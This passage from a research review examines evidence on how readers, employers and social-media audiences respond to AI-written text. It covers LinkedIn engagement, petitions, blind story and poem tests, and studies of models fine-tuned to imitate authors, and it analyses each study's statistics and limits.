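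Editing the model's draft still seems to help applicants. Most workers on Freelancer.com submitted the tool's letters almost unchanged. Cui and colleagues found that when the same worker spent one standard deviation longer on editing, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a difference of about two-thirds of the average rate for such letters. Workers may spend longer on jobs that suit them, which would exaggerate the benefit of editing. But in Galdin and Silbert's data, extra time on a machine-written proposal was associated with a lower tailoring score. If editing does help, employers must value something in the edited letters that a tailoring score doesn't measure.

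## LinkedIn posts: more reactions for AI-assisted writing

On LinkedIn, AI-assisted posts get slightly more engagement than other posts by the same people. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, analysed 995,629 public posts by 420,288 authors from June 2025 to February 2026. They defined engagement as the total number of reactions (such as likes) and comments on a post.

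### Comparing posts by the same author

The detector in this study, EditLens, sorts text into four classes, numbered from 0 for human-written to 3 for AI-generated, and gives each class a probability. Wu and colleagues turned these probabilities into an AI score between 0 and 1:

AI score = (p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃) / 3

A score of 0.5 may mean that a model edited the post moderately, or that the detector couldn't distinguish between the extremes. The average was 0.504, but posts from before ChatGPT averaged 0.390, and the detector classified 6.6% of them as AI-generated. A small difference between two posts by the same person could therefore be noise.

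For the main result, Wu and colleagues used the 559,149 posts whose authors had at least two in the data, and compared each post with the author's others:

log(1 + engagement) = 0.152 × (post's AI score − author's average score) + other terms

The other terms adjust for the author, the month and the day of the week. The logarithm keeps a few viral posts from dominating, since the median post had 76 reactions and comments and the top 1% had at least 5,074.

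An increase of 0.1 in the AI score corresponds to about 1.5% more engagement (e^0.0152 ≈ 1.015). A post that scored 1 would therefore get about 16% more engagement than one that scored 0 (1.015¹⁰ ≈ 1.16). Most posts' scores are much closer together. A difference of one standard deviation (0.131) corresponds to 2% more engagement, or one or two extra reactions on the median post.

Comparing different authors gives a different result. Authors whose average score was 0.1 higher got about 3.5% fewer reactions but 13.5% more comments. Heavy AI users wrote about different topics, came from different countries and more often asked readers to comment. Follower counts were missing for 63% of posts, so this comparison can't fully adjust for audience size. Comparing posts by the same author largely avoids the problem.

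### Authors who changed their habits

Wu and colleagues also split the posting history of 44,936 authors at its midpoint and compared the two halves, after adjusting for weeks of unusually high or low engagement.

| Author's average AI score | Authors | Engagement per post | Number of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose by at least 0.1 | 6,616 | +5.6% | +10.7% |
| Changed by less than 0.02 | 9,460 | +1.9% | −5.7% |
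| Fell by at least 0.1 | 6,314 | −6.4% | +4.5% |

Compared with the stable group, authors whose scores rose gained 3.7% and those whose scores fell lost 8.1%. The loss is the more reliable result, because when the analysis included authors with as few as two posts, the gain shrank to 0.9%, which could be due to chance, while the loss grew to 10.4%.

Other changes could produce the same pattern. Authors whose scores fell also wrote shorter posts and posted more often. Someone who switched from careful monthly essays to quick updates would probably get less engagement per post even if AI made no difference.

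### What accounts for the extra engagement

AI-assisted posts differed from the same authors' other posts in several ways that could affect engagement. To measure how much these differences mattered, Wu and colleagues ran a mediation analysis on ten features. For each feature, they estimated *a*, the change in the feature as the AI score goes from 0 to 1, and *b*, the change in log engagement per unit of the feature, holding the AI score and the other nine features constant. The product *a* × *b* is the part of the association between AI score and log engagement that the feature accounts for.

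For example, a post with a score of 1 was 27.5 percentage points less likely to contain a link than a post with a score of 0, so *a* is −0.275. Posts with links got about 17% less engagement, which makes *b* −0.19. The product is +0.052, about a third of the total association of 0.152.

| Features | How AI-assisted posts differed | Share of the association |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Longer | 59.9% |
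| Links | Fewer | 34.0% |
| Requests to comment, share or follow, and closing questions | More requests, fewer closing questions | 4.8% |
| Hashtags, emoji and bulleted lines | Fewer hashtags, more emoji and bullets | −3.2% |
| Sentiment | Slightly less positive | −3.1% |
| All ten | | 92.4% |

Features with negative shares lowered engagement. The paper's abstract mentions requests for engagement, but requests to comment, share or follow account for only about 2.5% of the association.

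With all ten features held constant, the coefficient on the AI score drops from 0.152 to 0.012, with a standard error of 0.013. Engagement is then 1% higher at the top of the AI score's scale than at the bottom, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. For comments, the coefficient is still 0.053, or about 5% across the scale, so the features don't fully explain the association between the AI score and comments.

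These data therefore give no good reason to think that LinkedIn's readers like a model's phrasing. A post written without AI would probably get about as many reactions if it had the same length and format and also had no link. Readers may still care about the phrasing, because they could like the clearer sentences but dislike the clichés, and the two effects could cancel out. Errors in the AI score would also push the remaining coefficient towards zero.

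Mediation analysis can't establish that the model caused the extra length either. People may write more about a new job or a finished project, polish the post more, and get more congratulations because the news is good. EditLens might also give longer texts higher scores regardless of who wrote them. Researchers could check this with the posts from before ChatGPT, because any link between length and score in those posts would come from the detector.

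### What a count of reactions leaves out

Wu and colleagues say their study is correlational. They did not randomly assign authors to use AI, and those who most want a post to spread may be the most likely to use it.

LinkedIn also decides who sees each post, and the study counts reactions but not views. A post seen by 1,000 people gets 50 reactions if 5% of them react, while a post seen by 1,200 gets 54 if only 4.5% do. If LinkedIn's ranking favoured long posts without links, AI-assisted posts would get more reactions even if readers liked them no better.

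LinkedIn has changed how it ranks posts since the data ended in February 2026. According to Engadget's *LinkedIn doesn't want your AI slop anymore*, the company now reduces the reach of engagement bait and of posts with obvious signs of AI, such as "it's not X, it's Y". The Decoder reports that posts LinkedIn flags as AI-generated and containing little opinion will mostly stay within the author's own network. The advantage Wu and colleagues measured may therefore have shrunk. LinkedIn has also reported a 40% drop in views of AI slop, but TechSpot points out that this covers only posts the company had already classified as slop.

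Some of the responses may have come from automated accounts. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, quotes LinkedIn's chief product officer as saying that the company blocks hundreds of thousands of automated slop comments a day. Wu and colleagues could not identify any that got through. If automated accounts preferred certain kinds of post, they could distort the comparison.

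Even a genuine comment may not show that the reader valued the post. Some authors promise to send something to anyone who comments with a particular word. Posts that asked for comments got about 60% more comments than the same author's other posts, but only 8% more reactions. People also click "like" to be polite to a colleague. The data don't distinguish types of reaction or record readers who found a post empty and scrolled past.

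### Reddit, Medium and other sites

A randomised experiment that did record disapproval found that AI can increase activity without pleasing readers. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 Americans into groups of five on a simulated platform to discuss cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, and the rest had one of four tools: a chatbot, suggested replies, feedback on drafts or conversation starters.

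All four tools made comments longer, and the chatbot raised the average from 18.8 to 28.6 words. All four also led to more dislikes, and participants with the chatbot or the conversation starters rated other people's comments as less informative and lower in quality. Suggested replies, however, drew more "love" reactions. Participants with AI tools suspected about 40% of the others of using AI, compared with 14% in the groups without tools, so suspicion may have lowered their ratings. Because the tools were assigned at random, this experiment is better evidence of cause than the LinkedIn data, though the conversations were short and between strangers.

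*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) compared votes on long Reddit comments that a detector classified as human or machine-written. It made 102 comparisons, each within one forum and one month, and found no consistent difference in 76. Machine comments did better in 25 of the other 26. Ten of those 26 comparisons came from r/relationship_advice, where a machine comment outscored a human one in about 64% of random pairs, ignoring ties.

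Seven more cases came from r/teenagers between April 2022 and May 2023, starting before ChatGPT was released. The early flagged comments were repetitive and lacked punctuation, so they provide little evidence about polished prose. Machine comments were also longer on average in every type of forum. La Cava and colleagues call their matching weak because it doesn't account for the topic or the author's popularity.

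On the blogging site Medium, by contrast, articles flagged as AI-generated got fewer reactions. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) compared 16,600 articles, half of them flagged. The flagged articles averaged 69 likes and 4.2 comments, while the others averaged 128 likes and 7.4 comments. The gap appeared among authors with small, medium and large followings, but the study compared different authors, so it could reflect who uses AI on Medium. On LinkedIn, authors who used more AI also got fewer reactions, even though the same person's posts got more reactions when they were AI-assisted.

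Trading is a more demanding measure of value than likes. Harvard's D3, a research institute, describes a study of an investment analysis site where AI-assisted articles received fewer comments and fewer editors' recommendations than human-written ones. Trading volume in the ten minutes around publication rose by 15.6% for human-written articles and 8.0% for AI-assisted ones. *@GrokSet* (2026) found that replies by the chatbot Grok on X got 8.3% fewer likes than human posts in the same conversation, but those readers knew that a machine was answering.

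There is less evidence on newsletters and newspapers. Axios' *Substack bets readers want to pay for content written by humans* (2026) reports that the newsletter platform Substack now lets users scan posts with the AI detector Pangram. This shows what the company expects of its readers, but not how they behave. *AI in the Newsroom*, a registered experiment with a regional newspaper, randomly assigns readers to articles written by journalists, language models or both, and is due to run until August 2027.

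### Why petitions did not benefit

Access to an AI tool brought no more signatures or comments on Change.org, but the comment result is compatible with the one from LinkedIn. On LinkedIn, the chance that a post had at least one comment rose by 2.9 percentage points across the whole AI scale. Access to the petition tool raised AI use by about 40 percentage points, so an equally large effect there would add about 1.2 points (0.4 × 2.9). In a September 2026 revision, Corpus and colleagues estimate a change of −2.5 points, with a 95% interval from −6.4 to 1.3, which includes a 1.2-point gain. If the tool caused the fall in signatures, that fall is harder to reconcile with the LinkedIn result.

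The petition study also gives reason for caution about the mediation analysis. Before the tool was introduced, longer petitions with a more varied vocabulary tended to do better. The tool made petitions longer and their vocabulary more varied, but support did not rise. Length may have predicted success because committed writers with more to say wrote longer petitions, in which case extra words from a model would not help. The same could be true of LinkedIn posts.

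The two platforms also differ. Reacting to a LinkedIn post takes one click, while signing a Change.org petition means giving a name and postcode in support of a cause, and only signers can comment. LinkedIn itself shows posts to readers, so promotion by the writer matters less than on Change.org. LinkedIn writers could also use any tool as much or as little as they liked, whereas Change.org's tool wrote whole drafts.

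The samples also differ in how much attention the writing received. Only 1.2% of the LinkedIn posts had no reactions or comments, so the sample probably contains few posts that went unnoticed, whereas most petitions never reached ten signatures. AI could help a post that already has an audience without helping an obscure petition find one.

Finally, AI-assisted posts may lose their advantage once everyone uses AI, as the signalling account predicts for petitions. Suppose a feed contains equal numbers of AI-assisted and other posts, and a reader with time to react to ten posts a day reacts to six AI-assisted posts and four others. AI-assisted posts then get 50% more reactions. If every author adopts AI, the reader still reacts to only ten posts. Individual authors can therefore have a reason to use AI even if it brings no extra attention to the platform as a whole. Wu and colleagues compared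 posts that competed for the same attention, while Corpus and colleagues measured what happened when a whole country got the tool.

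## Blind tests with general readers: stories, poems and news-site quizzes

Likes, signatures and job offers depend on many things besides the prose, so researchers have tested whether people enjoy what models write by asking them to rate stories and poems. General readers have usually rated the models' work slightly higher than human writers' work, though most of these tests used only a few texts.

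### Three stories by people and three by ChatGPT

*Bot or not* (Sears and Weisberg, 2026) is one of the most careful of these tests. In its first experiment, 1,682 American adults each read one story of about 1,000 words and rated its quality and how absorbing it was. According to Reason Why's *La paradoja de la escritura con IA*, three of the six stories were by human authors and had already appeared in literary magazines or collections, and ChatGPT 4.0 wrote the other three on similar themes. That version was several generations old by the time the article appeared in 2026.

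The researchers told half of the participants that a person had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who actually wrote it. Because everyone saw a label, the comparison was not strictly blind. But human and AI stories each carried both labels, so the labels' effects should cancel out in a comparison of average ratings.

Ratings ran from −3 to 3. For absorption, Reason Why reports an average of 1.42 for ChatGPT's stories and 1.00 for the human ones. Stories with a human label averaged 1.32 and stories with an AI label 1.10. If the effect of the text and the effect of the label simply add up, these four averages give an estimate for each combination:

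| | Told that a person wrote it | Told that ChatGPT wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's stories | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| Human stories | 1.11 | 0.89 |

The human label added 0.22 points, about half the 0.42-point gap between the texts. On this estimate, ChatGPT's stories would still score higher, 1.31 to 1.11, if every reader knew which stories were AI-generated. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) confirms that readers gave the highest ratings to AI stories they believed were human-written. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, people with a more positive view of AI gave higher ratings to stories labeled as AI-generated.

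Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, and that a human label added 3%. Percentages are a poor way to express ratings because they depend on where the scale starts. Ratings of 1.42 and 1.00 differ by 42%, but renumbering the scale from 1 to 7 turns them into 5.42 and 5.00, which differ by 8%. The 6% for quality probably corresponds to about 0.3 points.

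The practical size of these differences depends on how much readers' ratings varied. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, for example, the gap in absorption would be 0.3 standard deviations. A random reader of a ChatGPT story would then give a higher rating than a random reader of a human-written story about 58% of the time.

### Mistaking the better story for the human one

Sears and Weisberg ran two further experiments with a total of 905 people. They gave each participant two stories on the same theme, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and asked which was which. Il Foglio reports that participants were right 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other.

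With more than 400 people in each experiment, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points. Guessing could easily produce the 52%, but the 39% is more than four standard errors below 50%, too far to be explained by guessing. People in that experiment did see a difference between the stories, but most of them drew the wrong conclusion from it.

This could happen if readers assume the better story must be the human one. If 61% of readers prefer ChatGPT's story and every reader reasons this way, 39% will guess correctly. The label result fits this explanation, since people rated the same story lower when they thought a machine had written it. But accuracy differed by 13 points between the two experiments, which is also too much for chance, so it must depend partly on details such as the choice of stories or participants.

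People guessed better if they said they knew AI systems well, but not if they said they knew fiction well. Weisberg told Il Foglio that those with a literary background were less accurate. Regular users of AI may have learned to recognise patterns in its writing, while knowing good fiction doesn't help if both stories are competent.

### The New York Times quiz

On 9 March 2026 the *New York Times* published a quiz by the journalists Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson with five pairs of short passages. In each pair, a person wrote one passage and a model wrote the other. SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors* reports that 54% of the more than 86,000 people who took the quiz preferred the AI passages, and concludes that "the writing gap has closed".

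The quiz can't support that conclusion, even with 86,000 participants. A sample that large reduces random sampling error to about 0.2 percentage points, but readers of one newspaper who choose to take a quiz about AI may differ from other readers, and adding more of them doesn't correct for that. Participants also knew that each pair contained a machine's passage, so they could vote for whichever one they thought was human. Tures's *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?* quotes Roose and Thompson's statement that many readers had preferred AI writing in recent blind tests. That statement may also have influenced some answers.

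Five pairs are also too few to say much about writing in general. If people and models were equally good on average, and each pair were a fair coin toss, one side would win all five pairs in one quiz out of 16. The model did not win all five here, because readers split evenly over the passage from Cormac McCarthy's novel *Blood Meridian* and its AI counterpart, according to *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*.

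It is also unclear what the 54% counts. It could be the share of all choices that went to the AI passage, or the share of people who chose AI in at least three of their five pairs. In the second case, a very slight preference would be enough. If p is the chance of choosing the AI passage in any one pair, the chance of choosing it at least three times is:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

This comes to 54% when p is only about 52%.

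The passages were also unequal because the model, Claude Opus 4.5, received the human excerpt and had to "craft its own version using its own voice", so it started with a scene that a good writer had already imagined. Its version only had to work as a short passage, whereas McCarthy wrote the original as part of a novel. mleddy (2026), in *AI or Humans?*, adds that the AI had selected the human passages, that some were not especially good, and that many readers of American poetry would recognise one of them immediately.

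Another quiz, by the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR), asked readers to distinguish the opening sentences of five news articles from ChatGPT's versions. The average score across nearly 1,500 responses was 59.87%. About a third of readers got three right and fewer than 10% got all five. If every reader had the same 60% chance on each item, 35% would get three right and 8% all five, so the scores show no sign of an especially skilled group. The quiz didn't ask which openings readers preferred, and five openings are again too few for a general conclusion.

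### Poems, flash fiction and a library in Italy

AI writing also did well in earlier tests. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh compared poems by ChatGPT 3.5 with poems by writers such as Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson. Adrien reports in *An obsolete version of ChatGPT deemed more human than Shakespeare* that the 1,634 participants in the recognition test took ChatGPT's poems for human work more often than they did the poems written by people.

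For the ratings, Porter and Machery told a third of participants that a person had written the poems, told another third that AI had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote them. The last group therefore rated the poems blind, and Smithsonian magazine reports that it rated ChatGPT's poems higher on average. Here too, participants gave higher ratings when told that a person had written the poems.

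Jon Stone replied to the study in an article for the news site The Conversation, and the Cambridge Writing Centre's *AI Poetry Study* (2024) includes an extract. He was not worried that participants had been fooled, and pointed out that Porter and Machery never said AI could replace human poets, a conclusion that would need far more testing. A famous poem may also be hard to enjoy on first reading without notes or a teacher. The result is better evidence of how people respond to an unfamiliar poem than of which poems they would want to reread.

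In August 2025, the fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran a test that was fairer to human writers, using stories by living authors in a popular genre. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, readers rated eight stories of about 350 words for quality and classified each as human or AI. Lawrence, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Miles Cameron wrote the human stories. Readers preferred the AI stories overall. AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* reports that 964 readers took part, that ChatGPT 5 wrote the AI stories, and that readers as a group identified the origin of only three of the eight stories.

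These authors have sold around 15 million books between them, but most were novels. Lawrence (2025) says that voters in his tests like books but are less fond of short stories. In his first test, two years earlier, six of the eight entries scored three stars or fewer. Voters may therefore have been choosing the less disappointing of two options they didn't much like.

Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, avoided suspicion by not mentioning AI. In January 2025, 20 volunteers at a public library in Mortara, a small town in northern Italy, read a 1954 story by Alberto Moravia and two stories that ChatGPT-4o had written to imitate its plot and style. Eighteen rated all three.

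| Story | Mean score out of 10 | Standard deviation | First places, including ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravia | 6.83 | 1.71 | 6 |
| ChatGPT-4o, first story | 7.33 | 2.32 | 9 |
| ChatGPT-4o, second story | 7.42 | 1.93 | 7 |

Farrell calls the differences modest, and they could easily be due to chance. If readers' scores for different stories were unrelated, the gaps of 0.50 and 0.59 points would have standard errors of about 0.7 and 0.6. ChatGPT wrote two of the three stories, so picking winners at random would give it an average of 14.7 first places out of 22, close to the 16 it received.

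The readers' comments are more informative than their scores. One reader thought that Cesare Pavese might have written the first machine story, and readers associated the second with Pavese and Italo Calvino. Moravia's story reminded one reader of the English novelist Nick Hornby. Nobody mentioned the grammatical errors and traces of English that professional translators and translation students had noticed in the same machine stories when asked to find the AI. Two of the volunteers probably knew that Farrell studied AI text, but only one wrote that some of the stories were machine-made, and she identified both.

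### Ease of reading as an explanation

The usual explanation for these results is that readers prefer text that is easy to process. Porter and Machery suggested that non-experts prefer ChatGPT's poems because they are simpler, and mistake the difficulty of human poems for incoherence from a machine. The psychologist Cameron Jones, who had no part in the story experiments, told Il Foglio that models learn to be "a sort of average, inoffensive and accommodating individual". That fits the typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues found in the ratings used to train models, since raters and eventual readers could share a taste for the familiar.

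The Italian readers' comments offer some support. Readers often called ChatGPT's first story clear and fluid, while some found Moravia's confusing or long-winded. But others praised Moravia's story for its flow, and people explaining a score afterwards may not know why they gave it.

Some evidence also counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that readers prefer models' writing because its sentences are easier. Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o's grammar was denser than human authors'. On Change.org, the AI tool made petitions harder to read, but the graduate students still rated the later petitions as better written and more persuasive. In machine rewrites of news articles, rarer words lengthened predicted reading time and greater predictability shortened it, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

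A story with long sentences, however, may still be easy to follow if it has a conventional plot, states what its characters feel and ends with a clear moral. Several Italian readers described the machine stories as predictable, and some thought them too moralistic, which suggests that ChatGPT left readers little to work out. If readers were responding to this kind of ease, measures of word length or grammar would miss it.

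A direct test would have to change how easy a text is without changing who wrote it. Researchers could ask an author for two versions of the same story, one that explains a character's motives and one that leaves them implicit, and have a model write a similar pair. If ease explains the preference, readers should prefer the explicit version whether the author or the model wrote it, and the model's advantage should shrink when its story and the author's are equally easy. Säuberli and colleagues' method for steering a model towards easier or harder text could produce the model's pair. None of the tests above varied ease separately from authorship, so ease remains a plausible guess about why readers preferred the machine texts.

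Machine stories don't always do better than human ones. In the Indian magazine Down To Earth, Chu and Liu describe experiments with more than 2,000 people on transportation, the feeling of being carried into the world of a story. Human stories were generally more transporting, however they were labelled. The AI stories had longer sentences, which might have made them harder to become absorbed in. A preference for easy text could therefore explain this result as well as the opposite one, which is a reason to test that explanation directly before relying on it.

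### Few, short and hand-picked texts

Readers and texts are separate samples, and most of these tests had plenty of readers and very few texts.

| Test | Machine texts | Human texts | Length | Where the human texts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sears and Weisberg | 3 | 3 | About 1,000 words | Literary magazines and collections |
| New York Times quiz | 5 | 5 | Short passages | The model's own selection |
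| Lawrence | 4 | 4 | About 350 words | Four fantasy authors |
| Farrell | 2 | 1 | 1,331 to 1,807 words | A 1954 collection |

About 280 people read each story in Sears and Weisberg's first experiment, enough to measure its average rating quite precisely. But some stories are better than others whoever writes them. If s is the standard deviation of those average ratings among stories of the same kind, the difference between two groups of three stories has a standard error of:

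s × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.82s

If s is 0.4 points, the standard error is 0.33 points, and the 0.42-point gap in absorption is only 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Adding readers would not reduce the standard error, but using 14 stories of each kind would reduce it to 0.15 points. The experiment shows that people liked these three ChatGPT stories more than these three human ones, but it is much weaker evidence about ChatGPT's stories and published stories in general.

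The choice of human texts matters for the same reason. A test with three gripping thrillers might produce a different winner from one with three quiet literary stories. Moravia's story had to be short, and old enough to rule out any help from software, but neither requirement has much to do with what library visitors enjoy today. In several tests, researchers also had the model match the human text's theme, plot or style. Those tests measure how well a model can carry out a person's idea, but provide little evidence of whether it could come up with a good one.

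Short passages may also favour the machine. FlowingData (2026), a website about statistics and data graphics, argues that the passages in the New York Times quiz were too short to need sustained coherence, and that longer ones would favour people for now. Lawrence predicted that people would win every time in a contest between 20,000-word novellas. He never ran the contest, because he couldn't have found enough readers or persuaded busy authors to write the entries. He made this prediction in 2025, and models have improved a good deal since, so it may not hold for current ones.

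### One story or a hundred

Sears and Weisberg's participants read one or two stories, while people who read online come across AI writing many times a day. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Read accepts that most people "in a vacuum" would probably think well-prompted AI writing reads better. Repeated exposure to AI writing could reverse that preference.

Suppose a reader would give a model's story 7 out of 10 on first meeting and a typical human story 6.5. The model's stories resemble one another, so each one the reader has already finished takes 0.05 off the next. The rating of the nth story is then:

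7 − 0.05 × (n − 1)

The first machine story rates higher than the human one, the eleventh rates the same, and a hundred machine stories average about 4.5. If the human stories differ enough to avoid the penalty, they still average 6.5. These numbers are invented, but they show how a reader could prefer the machine's story in a blind test and still prefer a library of human stories. A test that gives each person one story measures only the first rating in the series.

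There is good evidence that models' stories resemble one another. Pohl, writing for the University of California, describes a 2024 study in which AI systems kept answering one prompt with slight variations on the same story, while people's stories varied more. Doshi and Hauser found that stories by people who had taken only ideas from GPT-4 also resembled one another, though less strongly.

Nobody seems to have tested whether the resemblance tires readers of fiction. Much of the psychology behind typicality bias suggests that familiarity can also make people like something more. Fans of detective series and romance novels, for example, read dozens of similar books and still want more. But they may tolerate a repeated plot more easily than a repeated phrase, or a favourite author's habits more easily than a chatbot's.

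Sales offer an indirect clue to whether readers tire of AI writing, since buyers can return to an author or give up. Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, mentions a study by Tuhin Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published titles, in which those with signs of AI sold less than the others. Boredom could explain the difference, but so could weaker covers, less promotion or authors who put less work into each book. Another hint is that people who knew AI systems well were better at guessing authorship, which suggests that readers learn to notice a model's habits. But readers may notice these habits without disliking them, and those who recognise a machine's style may also mark the story down because a machine wrote it.

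To separate these possibilities, researchers could give one group twenty stories by a single model over several weeks and another group twenty stories by different people, without saying who wrote them, and record the ratings and how many readers keep going. A third group, with twenty stories by one human author, would show whether readers tire of machine prose or of any single voice. Lawrence's test might already provide a little evidence. If readers saw the eight stories in different orders, one could check whether an AI story scored lower when it came after the other three.

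## Trained writers, general readers and models that imitate one author

People with training in fiction often judge machine prose differently from the general readers in these blind tests. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, showed both groups the same passages. The latest version, from March 2026, has 10,920 blind judgements of passages in which people and models imitated well-known authors. Trained writers strongly preferred the human imitations when the model worked from instructions and examples, but their preference changed when the researchers trained a model on the author's books.

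### How people and models imitated fifty authors

The human passages came from 28 writers at leading American creative writing programmes, nearly all of them Master of Fine Arts (MFA) students or recent graduates. The fifty authors they imitated included Virginia Woolf, Han Kang and Stephen King. Three writers imitated each author. They received $75 per passage of up to 450 words and had no time limit.

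The writers worked from detailed instructions, which five doctoral students in English helped prepare. The instructions contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style, and a summary of one real passage. The writers' task was to write a new version of that passage in the author's voice.

In the first condition, prompting, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions as the writers, and matched each of the 150 human passages with one machine passage for the same author.

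The second condition was fine-tuning. The researchers bought the e-books of 30 living authors, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o summarise each one. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the original passages. Each copy wrote one new passage, which was compared with each of the three human imitations of that author, making 90 pairs.

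The researchers excluded the passage to be imitated from the fine-tuning data, though GPT-4o's original training data may have included the same novel. They found little copying. Phrases from the author's books made up 10.2% of the words in the imitation of Kazuo Ishiguro, the highest share, and did not appear in five other imitations. GPT-4o also corrected grammar, typing errors and awkward constructions in the fine-tuned models' passages. The human passages apparently were not corrected this way, since one that appears in the paper contains a misspelling.

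The 28 writers also served as judges, but never of their own work. The other judges were 516 general readers with college degrees, recruited online in the United States and Britain. Three trained writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair twice. To judge quality, they saw the two imitations and chose the better-written one. To judge style, they also saw the author's original and chose the imitation that matched it more closely.

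### What each group preferred

An odds ratio above 1 favours the machine, and one below 1 favours the human writer.

| | Trained writers: odds ratio (95% interval) | Chose the machine | General readers: odds ratio (95% interval) | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, style | 0.16 (0.08–0.29) | 29% | 1.06 (0.90–1.25) | 51% |
| Prompted, quality | 0.13 (0.06–0.28) | 27% | 1.82 (1.53–2.15) | 57% |
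| Fine-tuned, style | 8.16 (4.69–14.20) | 74% | 16.65 (13.03–21.28) | 80% |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 1.87 (1.16–3.02) | 58% | 5.42 (4.41–6.66) | 70% |

These odds ratios are easy to misread. An odds ratio of 8.16 might seem to mean that trained writers chose the machine eight times out of nine, but they chose it about three times out of four. The analysis enters every judgement twice, once for each passage in the pair. If p is the chance that a reader picks the machine's passage, its odds are p/(1 − p) and the human passage's odds are (1 − p)/p. Dividing the first by the second gives:

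odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

If the probability p of choosing the machine's passage is 0.74, the machine's odds are about 2.85, and squaring that gives about 8.1. The trained writers picked the human passage roughly two and a half times as often as the one from a prompted model. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe this as a six- to eight-fold preference for human work.

The trained writers also rejected some models more than others. On quality, they chose GPT-4o and Gemini in 19% of comparisons each and Claude in 43%, though Claude's interval of 33 to 54% includes an even split. General readers, by contrast, chose GPT-4o most often, in 62% of comparisons, followed by Claude in 60% and Gemini in 50%.

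The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-4o, so comparing its results before and after shows the effect of fine-tuning most directly. Its share of quality choices rose from 19% to 58% among trained writers and from 62% to 70% among general readers. The prompted test covered all 50 authors and the fine-tuned test only 30, but this doesn't explain the change, because fine-tuning raised its share for 29 of those 30 authors on style and 24 on quality when all readers were pooled.

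The evidence that trained writers preferred the fine-tuned passages is much stronger for style than for quality. The published intervals account for one reader making many judgements, but not for several readers judging the same pair. Trained writers often agreed about the quality of the fine-tuned pairs, with a kappa of 0.67, so a second or third opinion on a pair added less information than a new pair would have. If kappa is treated as the correlation between their verdicts, the 270 judgements carry about as much information as 270/(1 + 2 × 0.67), or 115, independent ones. The interval around the 58% preference on quality then runs from 49 to 67%, which just includes an even split. Each machine passage also appears in three pairs, which adds uncertainty. On style, the preference would hold even if each of the 30 machine passages counted as a single observation.

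*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a follow-up paper, gives larger figures for the same trained writers. They preferred the human passage for quality in 82.7% of prompted pairs and the machine's in 62% of fine-tuned ones. These are majority verdicts, which exaggerate a preference. If three judges each have a 73% chance of choosing the human passage and decide independently, the majority will choose it about 82% of the time. The follow-up also used only 131 general readers and found no significant difference between them and the trained writers after fine-tuning. With 516 general readers, the difference is clear, and they favour the fine-tuned model more strongly than trained writers do.

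### Why the two groups disagree

Every judge had to explain each choice in a few sentences, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon compared the explanations. General readers tended to prefer writing that flowed well, was organised and was easy to follow. When they mentioned emotion, they usually called a passage moving or powerful without saying what made it so. David Foster Wallace was famous for very long sentences, and one general reader criticised an imitation of him for its "unbearably long" sentences.

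Trained writers explained their choices at greater length than general readers, averaging 126 words against 79, and more often quoted the lines they meant. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' motives and whether an image served the theme. They also agreed with one another far more on the quality of prompted pairs, with a kappa of 0.41. The general readers' kappa was 0.08, barely better than chance. General readers chose prompted models 57% of the time, but they agreed too little for this to show a shared taste. Some may have had firm but different preferences, and others may have chosen almost at random, although the researchers excluded people who rushed or used AI to write their explanations.

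*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found a similar division in five existing collections of ratings, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. It measured 17 features of each story, estimated how much each feature mattered to each reader, and grouped readers with similar priorities. One group, mostly non-experts, cared most about readability and richness of the text. The other, mostly experts, cared more about the development of themes, variety of rhetoric and changes in emotion. Studies can therefore reach opposite verdicts on AI fiction if their readers come from different groups.

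The judges' instructions may also have influenced the results. Judges were told to consider coherence, fluency (defined as natural and smooth writing) and effectiveness, with no mention of originality. A general reader who took this literally would have had good reason to choose a smooth, conventional passage.

As in the story tests, passages may have seemed easy because they left little to work out, even if their sentences were not simple. Across the 330 passages, those that a detector rated as more machine-like tended to have lower readability scores (a correlation of −0.23). If higher scores mean easier text, as the measure's name suggests, the machine-like passages were slightly harder to read, although the paper describes their syntax as simpler. Spelling out what a character feels can help some readers but irritate others. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *When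 AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon says that over-explained emotions and stock metaphors particularly bothered the trained writers.

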